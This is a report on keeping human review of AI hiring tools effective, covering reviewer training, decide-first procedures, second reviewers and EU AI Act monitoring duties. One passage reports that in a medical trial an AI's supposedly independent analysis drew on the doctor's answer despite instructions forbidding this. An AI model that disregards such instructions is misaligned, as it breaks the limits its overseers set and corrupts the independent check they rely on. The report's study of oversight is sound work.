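These results are more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even after practice, about one in five students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment overlooked each fault that the automation missed.

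If the recruiters in the invented example practise only on misread registration numbers, the employer should therefore expect them to get only a little better at spotting clashing employment dates, which the system fails to flag.

### Why people need to learn the right answer

The students in the simulator could eventually see that something had gone wrong with the spacecraft. Recruiters rarely get such a signal, because they don't see how a nurse they wrongly rejected would have done the job.

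Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters with chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, so most participants could not easily check the advice.

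When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently correct assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the correct assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Participants generally relied heavily on the assistant at first and became more cautious only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

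Feedback after a few cases still teaches people only roughly how reliable an assistant is. The 123 students in the first experiment did not clearly distinguish an assistant that was right half the time from one that was always wrong. The invented system is wrong one time in ten, which is even harder to learn from five cases. The experiment also measured whether people learned to distrust a bad assistant. Recruiters, however, must find the bad recommendations of a mostly good one, so they need to know where its errors are concentrated.

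### Lessons built from a model's own errors

Training can use examples chosen to show where a particular model fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, recruited 150 crowdworkers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer each question themselves or hand it to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

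Fifty of the participants first worked through nine selected examples. After each one they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, and wrote down what they had learned. A correct lesson would be, for example, that the AI was bad at questions about football. Only 25 participants drew the right lessons. They later scored about nine points higher than the other 25 on a measure of how closely answers matched the correct text.

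More capable people may simply have been better at both drawing lessons and answering questions. Across all 50, teaching brought no clear gain over a group that had no lessons (58.2 against 57.6). The comparison was somewhat unfair to teaching, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Since half of the participants had failed to work out the pattern, the next version told them what it was. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built the lessons as follows:

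1. They collected people's answers with and without the AI, to find out when people used its advice and how well they did alone.
2. An algorithm looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model described each group in words. The software then found cases that the description wrongly included or left out, and the language model revised it.
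4. Each learner saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on different types of case.
5. For each group, the learner answered one example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and the accuracy of people and AI on such cases.
6. At the end, the learner repeated every lesson they had got wrong.

The algorithm chooses groups by how much a new rule would improve on people's existing habits:

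gain = errors under current habits − errors if people followed the rule

Suppose the invented employer has 60 past applications with scanned documents. Its recruiters made 18 errors on them with the system's help and would have made eight if they had ignored its recommendations, so a rule to ignore the system on scans has a gain of ten. If recruiters already ignored it on scans, the gain would be zero and teaching them the rule would waste their time, however often the system was wrong. The method also limits the size of each group and can require that the same action be better in most of its cases, so that one rule suits the whole group.

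The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with 50 participants in each condition. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone saw the card, so the experiment measured what the lessons added to it.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
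| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons, advice on screen about when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 percentage points and made people decide faster. People pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, so the lessons did not work by making everyone more suspicious of the AI. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty.

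It is less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback but without the descriptions, on examples chosen by a different method, and reached 80.4%. The difference between that and the 82.6% reached with the descriptions could easily be due to chance, so much of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice with feedback.

An employer with eight recruiters does not need the algorithm. If its test on 300 past applications found about 30 wrong recommendations, someone who knows the job can sort them by cause in an afternoon. The groups will be small, so a pattern based on two or three cases may not hold for other applications.

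### Why rare errors get through

People learn little from experience about errors they almost never encounter. Slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies, the US science advisory body, give the example of a failure so rare that the typical user never sees it. Suppose one of the invented system's faults affects one application in 1,000. Each recruiter reviews 1,250 applications a year, so each has a 29% chance of not encountering the fault that year. On average, two or three of the eight recruiters would not encounter it.

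People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. With A and R again standing for the costs of accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one, a reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should reject an output only if:

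P(evidence if wrong) ÷ P(evidence if right) > (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (R ÷ A)

If missing an error and raising a false alarm are equally harmful and 10% of outputs are wrong, rejecting an output is justified only if the evidence is at least nine times more likely with a wrong output than with a right one. If 1% are wrong, it must be at least 99 times more likely. A recruiter who lets odd-looking rare cases through may therefore be making few mistakes overall. The recruiter's approach fails if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms but the recruiter treats the two as equally harmful, or if the recruiter stops checking because the last 50 files were fine.

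### Planting errors in live work

Airport security partly solves this problem with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images during ordinary shifts. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who miss it are told of the mistake. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and they get feedback on every inserted one.

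Laboratory research supports the principle. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people stay alert later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. It is much harder to show that airport screeners get better at detecting real bombs, because there are too few real bombs to measure this. Screeners might also learn to recognise the artificial pictures, which would raise their scores without improving security.

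The same research found that how rare a target is mainly affects how readily people report one, not how well they can tell targets from other objects. Planted errors may therefore make recruiters quicker to overrule all recommendations, including correct ones, so they are better suited to recommendations to reject a candidate than to recommendations to invite one.

The EDPS checklist recommends something similar. Its "red team" exercises regularly introduce anomalies into reviewers' work and record how accurately and quickly the reviewers respond. The anomalies should neither harm the reviewers' performance nor affect anyone outside. The checklist also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks so that they don't get used to approving everything.

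Text and rankings raise problems that an X-ray image does not:

- A weapon is visible in the picture, but a wrong recommendation may look the same as a right one. The evidence against it has to be somewhere in the file, or recruiters will learn only to guess.
- Moving one candidate up a ranking pushes others down. The employer would have to plant the error in a copy of the whole list, so that no real applicant loses a place.
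- In an AI-written summary, a planted false sentence should resemble the system's real mistakes. An absurd one would train recruiters to look for absurdities.

If the employer adds one planted error for every 20 real applications, each recruiter gets about 62 extra cases a year. At six minutes each, these would take the whole team about 50 hours. The share of wrong recommendations recruiters see would rise only modestly, from 10% to a little over 14%. But for the fault that affects one application in 1,000, even five planted cases a year would mean a recruiter sees it several times as often.

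### Keeping training current

The experiments provide little evidence of how long the benefits of practice last, so any fixed interval for repeating the training is a guess. The extra checking among the 88 students persisted through two hours of work, and the 45 people in the other experiment took their test after a week.

An update to the system is a better reason to retrain staff than a fixed schedule. Peh and colleagues advise rechecking every question in a test of AI use whenever the model changes, because the new model may do better or worse on it. Practice cases need the same check. The hypothetical employer can run its 300 past applications through the new version and compare the results with the recruiters' earlier unaided judgements.

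Suppose the new version gets 18 of the 30 cases right that the old one got wrong, but makes nine new errors. The employer should stop using those 18 cases as examples of errors, keep the other 12 and add the nine new ones. It should also tell recruiters which old warnings no longer apply.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

Practice on wrong outputs assumes that reviewers can recognise the right answer. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when an operator in an industrial plant has to take over from automation, something has usually gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Yet a recruiter who has spent two years confirming recommendations may have had little practice at judging a nursing CV alone.

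The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before, and in 22.4% after they had become used to working with AI on other patients.

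This drop is worrying, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed. Critics noted that the workload had risen from 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. Since AI normally helps doctors find more, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have had less time. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

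An experiment with the same spacecraft simulation was more reassuring about judgement. People whose aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs showed no significant loss in their own ability to diagnose faults. But they did not improve at managing faults by hand, while people with less automated aids did. This suggests people are most likely to lose, or fail to develop, the skills they no longer use at all. The experiment lasted hours rather than years, so it can't rule out slower losses.

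Unaided skill also seems to be linked to resistance to bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their own first estimates relied less on the AI's. This finding is a correlation, and confidence is not the same as skill, but it is a reason to keep recruiters in practice at working without AI.

The EDPS recommends testing reviewers periodically without the system. The invented employer could have each recruiter handle one vacancy a year by hand, with a colleague checking a few of the decisions. If results on those vacancies get worse, more practice on AI errors will not be enough, and recruiters will need to do more ordinary selection work.

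### A practice session for the invented recruiters

The eight recruiters could do the following in about two and a half hours each, or 20 hours in total. All the details are invented.

1. For ten minutes, the team leader explains that one recommendation in ten is wrong and shows which types of application have the most errors.
2. Each recruiter reviews 12 past applications alone, on the usual screen and with six minutes for each. Five recommendations or outputs are faulty. In two the system has misread a registration number, in one it has marked down a career break, in one it has misapplied a job requirement, and in one it has failed to flag clashing dates. Two of the seven correct recommendations look wrong at first sight.
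3. Before deciding, the recruiter writes down the fact in the file that supports the decision.
4. After each case, the recruiter sees the right answer, where the evidence was, and a sentence on when the system makes this mistake.
5. Recruiters finish with a new example of each kind of error they missed.

The employer should not use these 12 cases in its seeded-error test, or recruiters may pass by remembering them. If the baseline test has already used 20 of the 30 known errors, ten remain for practice, and the employer will have to collect more from live work before it can test again.

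| Feature | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Right answer after every case | Jones and colleagues found that feedback was necessary for people to learn whether an assistant was reliable. They tested students and whole assistants, not single outputs. |
| Every main kind of error, including a missing warning | Good evidence from simulators that practice on one kind does not protect against another |
| A sentence on when the system fails | Half of the participants in the 2021 experiment could not work out the pattern themselves. Lessons that stated it helped on one task out of two. |
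| Another try at errors the recruiter missed | Part of Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, but they did not test it separately |
| Five faulty cases in 12 | Short bursts of frequent targets helped in visual search. The exact number is a guess. |
| Correct recommendations that look wrong | A guess, meant to stop recruiters from rejecting everything unusual |
| Writing down the supporting fact | A guess, based on students who looked at the evidence without taking it in |
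| Two and a half hours, repeated after major updates | The length is a guess. An update is a sound reason to repeat the session, but nobody has established how often to do so otherwise. |

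## Changing the review procedure where training falls short

Even a well-trained recruiter who sees "reject" at the top of the screen reads the file with that word in mind. The employer can also change the procedure, for example by hiding the recommendation until the recruiter has decided or by having a second person judge the same file. Some of these changes reduce over-reliance, but often partly by making people overrule the AI more even when it is right.

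### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Researchers call steps that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

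| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed total accuracy, so people must have become less accurate when the AI was right, offsetting most of their gain when it was wrong. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the steps reduced reliance on correct predictions. With a gain of 19 points on wrong suggestions and a loss of five on right ones, a forcing step improves total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The invented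 employer's system is wrong 10% of the time, so the same changes in accuracy would add errors overall. The step could still be worthwhile if missing a good nurse is much worse than holding an unnecessary interview.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among those with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

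In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that overall performance differed little between doctors who saw an AI's opinion from the start and those who decided alone first. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to diagnose written cases in one of these two ways, with the second group seeing the AI's opinion after deciding. Average scores were 85% for doctors who saw the AI first and 82% for those who decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% before they saw the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by about nine points. Deciding first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first, but this difference was not significant.

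The trial shows that hiding good advice has a drawback, but it can't show which order protects people better when the advice is wrong, because nobody planted errors in the AI's advice. The transcripts suggested that the AI's supposedly independent analysis drew on the doctor's answer, although its instructions forbade this. An employer whose recruiters decide first should therefore keep their decisions out of the system until the AI has produced its own analysis.

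People who write down their own decision before seeing the AI's can still be influenced by it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which family doctors estimated a patient's cancer risk, saw an AI's estimate and then moved their own a little over half of the way towards it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a review procedure for accountants, warns of the opposite risk, that compulsory checks can make reviewers more attached to a mistaken first view. It also warns that the checks can become a formality.

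Recruiters would record "invite" or "reject" and one supporting fact before seeing the software's recommendation. If they disagreed with the recommendation, they would review the application again. The employer can adopt this procedure without the provider's help if recruiters can open applications outside the screening software. Otherwise, the provider needs to add a setting that hides the recommendation. At an extra half minute per application, the procedure takes 83 hours a year. The employer should not use it only for recommended rejections, because recruiters would then know that every application in the queue had been recommended for rejection.

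Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing, because extra typing discouraged Beck and colleagues' participants. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such steps in single sessions. It is therefore unknown whether recruiters would still think hard after six months.

### Explanations that are quick to check

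Many vendors offer an explanation beside each recommendation, but an explanation can make an output look competent even to someone who doesn't check it. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation saves no effort in an easy maze, but in a hard one, people can quickly spot an error if the AI's marked route runs through a wall.

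A more recent experiment combined explanations with forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network (264 participants) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 participants). The researchers gave them the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left some of the work to them. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but full ones reduced it more. People could verify the answer in both tasks, so the results fit the maze experiments better than they fit the idea that people benefit from having to struggle.

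An explanation such as "low match with the nursing profile" is nearly useless to a recruiter, because checking it means assessing the whole application. "No valid registration number found; see page 1, line 6" takes ten seconds to check, and if the number is there, the recruiter has found the error. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends testing explanations linked to evidence against predictions without explanations and against people working alone. The employer can run a small version of that test, but the provider has to supply the explanations.

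If the system fails to detect clashing employment dates, it won't highlight them, and a recruiter who reads only the highlighted lines will miss them too. Recruiters should use the time that highlighting saves to read the rest of the file.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people focus on doubtful recommendations if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations with a score of 90% are right. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that scores helped people judge when to trust an AI without improving the accuracy of the decisions people and the AI made together. In the meal experiment, adding a score when the AI was unsure made no significant difference to people who already saw an explanation.

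Confidence scores are less dependable for chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, it is still difficult to calculate how likely a long answer is to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* adds that the probability a model gives to its next words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. Expressing doubt in words can help somewhat. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed with a chatbot less often and answered more accurately when it began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

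The provider has to supply the score, but the employer can check it on the 300 past applications from its own test. If 100 of the recommendations have scores above 90% and 15 of those are wrong, the scores are too high, and a recruiter who relaxes on seeing "95%" will miss errors. Scores that are too high can still be useful for sorting if the lower-scoring recommendations are wrong more often.

### A second reviewer

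Two people catch more errors than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. In the early cockpit experiments, students who worked in pairs did no better than those who worked alone. Beck and colleagues note that when two people labelling data check the same AI suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of the result, because the suggestion may have misled both. A second recruiter should therefore not see the first recruiter's decision, and ideally should not see the AI's recommendation either.

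What happens when the two disagree matters just as much. In the invented baseline test, recruiters accepted 60% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of right ones. If those rates applied to all 10,000 applications and reviewers' mistakes were independent, the results would be as follows.

| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
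| One reviewer | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Two reviewers, either can overrule the AI | 360 | 878 | 1,238 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overrule it | 840 | 23 | 863 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 648 | 65 | 713 |

Letting either of two reviewers overrule the AI catches the most wrong outputs. Compared with one reviewer, it stops 240 more wrong outputs but causes 428 more wrongful overrides. Even before counting the extra time, it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does at least 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Adding a third reviewer and taking a majority vote gives the fewest mistakes in total, but it lets through more wrong outputs than a single reviewer does, because a majority vote amplifies what most individuals do and most of these recruiters miss a given error.

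Real reviewers are not independent, so the actual differences would be smaller. The method is also expensive, because a second six-minute review of every application takes another 1,000 hours a year. But the employer can use it without the provider's help, and could limit the extra hours by using second reviewers only for the rejections most likely to be wrong.

### Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy

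People who expect to justify a decision may check it more carefully. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated cockpit when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, researchers found no effect from imposing accountability, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation made fewer errors.

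Paying people for accuracy has had inconsistent effects too. It reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, where people could find the right answer with effort, but Beck and colleagues' bonuses had no consistent effect on a harder task. Merely reminding people of their responsibility, as in the recruitment dashboard experiment, seems even less effective.

Accountability also requires a fair measure of accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, lists later job performance as one outcome to consider in its hiring example. Job performance gives the employer information about the people it hired, but not about the nurse it wrongly rejected. The employer could instead have a colleague re-examine a random 5% of applications without seeing the earlier decision. This takes 50 hours a year and needs nothing from the provider.

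Those 500 applications would include about 50 wrong recommendations, or six per recruiter, so discussing the errors as a team makes more sense than ranking recruiters. The discussion should cover correct recommendations that recruiters overrode as well as wrong ones they missed.

### When people with AI beat either alone

All of these procedures assume that a person improves on the AI, but the largest reviews of the evidence show that this often doesn't happen. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI, but adding a person often lowered performance where the AI was better.

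Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
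| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are differences measured in standard deviations, so an advantage of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outperform roughly 70% of people working alone. The loss against the better of the two is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. It may also be slightly exaggerated, since picking the better score afterwards favours whichever side was lucky. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments produced the same pattern.

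People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the experiments that divided the work may differ in other ways too. The invented employer could let the software extract qualifications and dates while recruiters judge unusual careers, which may work better than having both assess the whole application.

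### Sending only some cases to people

Reviewers can also spend their time where it is most useful. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. According to results published in 2025, radiologists using the second procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard one, with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms.

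In the trial, a radiologist still read every image and saw the AI's marks on it, so the results support varying the amount of review but not dropping it. The employer could apply the same principle by sending a second recruiter the 2,000 rejections most likely to be wrong, which would take 200 hours instead of 1,000.

The deployer could choose files for the second review by confidence score. Without the provider's help, it could use its own test results, for example by choosing files with foreign qualifications if the error rate for them is high. Confidence alone is a poor guide, because a system that misreads a registration number may report high confidence that the number is invalid. The deployer should also give a few hundred randomly chosen files the second review.

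### The case for less review

If the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the employer might do better to use its outputs without human review. In the invented baseline, review raises total errors from 1,000 to 1,050 and takes 1,000 hours. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes some real evidence from recruitment at 15 service companies, where managers who more often made exceptions to job test results hired people who did worse on average. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where those overseers have proved effective at preventing harm in the given case.

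The legal reply is strong for rejections, because the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions applies no matter how accurate the software is. The AI Act doesn't require a person to read every output, so it seems to allow lighter review of invitations if the provider's instructions do too.

Applicants are also owed more than accuracy. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that the clinical expert should keep the authority to decide and accountability for the decision, but concedes that the law hasn't settled who is responsible when a joint decision harms a patient. A rejected applicant can reasonably want someone who understood the application and can answer for the result.

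These arguments justify real human involvement, but a recruiter who confirms everything in 20 seconds provides neither empathy nor accountability. Deployers could move the human effort to appeals, where a person listens to each applicant who objects. That would help applicants who suspect an error and know they can object, but the nurse whose registration number the system misread may never learn why she was rejected.

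Errors can also fall unevenly between groups, even when the total is low. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined almost 59,000 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. Recruiters' own searches produced candidate lists that were fairer between men and women than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the others, and the company doesn't know who was hired. The result is more encouraging than that of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, possibly because Jobindex's recruiters added their own candidates instead of only choosing between those the AI had assessed.

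The employer therefore can't justify dropping review of rejections by average accuracy alone, but evidence that its reviewers add errors can justify changing how they work.

### When the system is an agent

Suppose the employer replaces its screening software with an AI agent that sorts incoming applications, checks professional registers, scores candidates, drafts emails and books interviews. At 30 steps per application, the agent takes 300,000 steps a year. Reviewing each step for ten seconds would take 833 hours, and ten seconds is rarely enough to judge one. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, about 14% of applications will contain at least one wrong step.

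Early errors are the most dangerous because later steps build on them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example from software development. One agent links a small change to the wrong problem report, a person approves the link without checking, and other agents then write misleading summaries and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. In recruitment, an agent might file a nurse's application under an administrative vacancy and then write a rejection that fits that vacancy, so a recruiter who reads only the reasons will not notice the error.

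One response is to review the agent's plan before it acts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people check AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, with planted errors in three of the five tasks. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

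People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate answers. But that analysis also reversed the result for tasks with planted errors, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. Participants found considering changes more helpful than examining assumptions, although it was less effective.

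There is little other evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), on AI-written changes to software, finds limited research on how reviewers turn their concerns into decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures of reliance assume a person accepts or rejects a single output, whereas reliance on a conversational system builds up over many exchanges.

Until better evidence appears, the employer could have people check the agent's work at the points where an error spreads or becomes hard to undo. A recruiter would confirm the vacancy and the extracted qualifications before scoring, and approve every rejection before the agent sends it. Someone would also follow a random sample of applications through all 30 steps. The provider has to build the pauses for these checks and a readable log, so the employer should ask for both before buying.

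### Choosing a procedure

With its present screening software, the invented employer could start by having recruiters decide first and giving the riskiest rejections a second review. Both steps together would take about 7.7 minutes per application. The employer should try the combination on half of the team and compare both error rates with those under the old procedure, because the evidence is too mixed to assume that it works. The times below are estimates, averaged over all 10,000 applications and based on the six-minute review.

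| Procedure | Evidence | Minutes per case | Provider's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown first | The invented baseline: recruiters accept 60% of wrong outputs | 6 | None |
| Decide first, then see the recommendation | Less over-reliance in 2021, with no gain in total accuracy; later results mixed | 6.5 | Perhaps, to hide the recommendation |
| Explanation that points to a line in the file | Good where checking is quicker than doing the task | 6 | Needed |
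| Confidence score | Weak as a way to improve decisions; may help to sort cases | 6 | Needed |
| Second reviewer for every case | Depends on independent judgement and on the rule for disagreements | 12 or more | None |
| Second reviewer for the 2,000 riskiest rejections | Principle supported by a large screening trial, but not tested on CVs | 7.2 | None if the employer sorts by its own test results |
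| Re-examination of a random 5% | Mixed results for accountability | 6.3 | None |
| One minute for invitations, six for rejections | No direct trial; interviewers provide a later check | 5 | None, if the instructions allow it |
| No review of rejections | May reduce total errors if reviewers are poor, but generally unlawful under the GDPR | Below 1 | Irrelevant |

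## Monitoring review in use and stopping when it fails

An update, a busy month or a change of staff can weaken any procedure the employer chooses. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use and, in some situations, to stop using them. Like the rest of Article 26, it will apply to the invented employer from December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Article 26(5) requires

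Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the instructions set the minimum they must watch. If the provider warns that accuracy falls on scanned documents, the deployer should at least track errors on scans. Where relevant, deployers also pass information to the provider, which must monitor how its systems perform after sale.

A deployer must suspend use of the system when it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which the potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A system that began marking down every applicant with a foreign-sounding name would very probably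 meet that test, but one misread registration number would not. The employer needs only a reason to think there may be such a risk, so it should not wait for the provider to confirm the fault.

If recruiters caused the harm by ignoring the instructions, for example by using the system for excluded vacancies, the employer's main duty under Article 26(1) is to correct that use. The employer may not know at first whether they did, and pausing the system while it finds out is safer.

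Serious incidents have their own rules. The Act defines them as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

| What the employer finds | What it must do | Whom it must tell | How fast |
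|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's monitoring | Pass it on | Provider | No deadline in Article 26 |
| Use as instructed may create a risk | Report it and suspend use | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay |
| A serious incident | Report it | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |

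The European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules* (2025).

Under the draft, an incident can be reportable even if a person made the final decision, such as a recruiter who confirmed an AI system's discriminatory rejection. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. But the draft treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it is serious and affects many people. The Act's definition contains no such minimum, so an employer that finds one clearly discriminatory rejection can't be sure a court would agree that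 it doesn't have to be reported.

Under the draft, the deployer would take over the provider's reporting duties if the provider can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, ten if the incident may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 15 days can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the legal text in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). A recruiter who waits a week to tell anyone about an incident could therefore use up almost half of that time.

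Whoever investigates an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. An employer can't examine the vendor's model, but it can stop the automatic deletion of logs and ask the vendor to postpone updates.

### Keeping logs, and the rule for financial institutions

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for recruitment. In Ireland, for example, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint, and can get up to 12 for good reason. An employer that deletes its logs after six months could lose evidence it needs to answer a complaint. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so an employer that chooses a longer period should record why.

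Banks, insurers and other financial institutions already have to follow EU rules on internal governance. Under Article 26(5), complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty, and under Article 26(6) the institution keeps the logs with its other regulatory documents. The exception refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so an institution should assume it still has to suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents.

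The exception depends on the type of organisation, not on what it uses the AI for. A bank that uses AI to screen CVs therefore seems to be covered too, although rules written for credit and market risk may give little guidance on monitoring recruitment software.

### Describing oversight in an impact assessment

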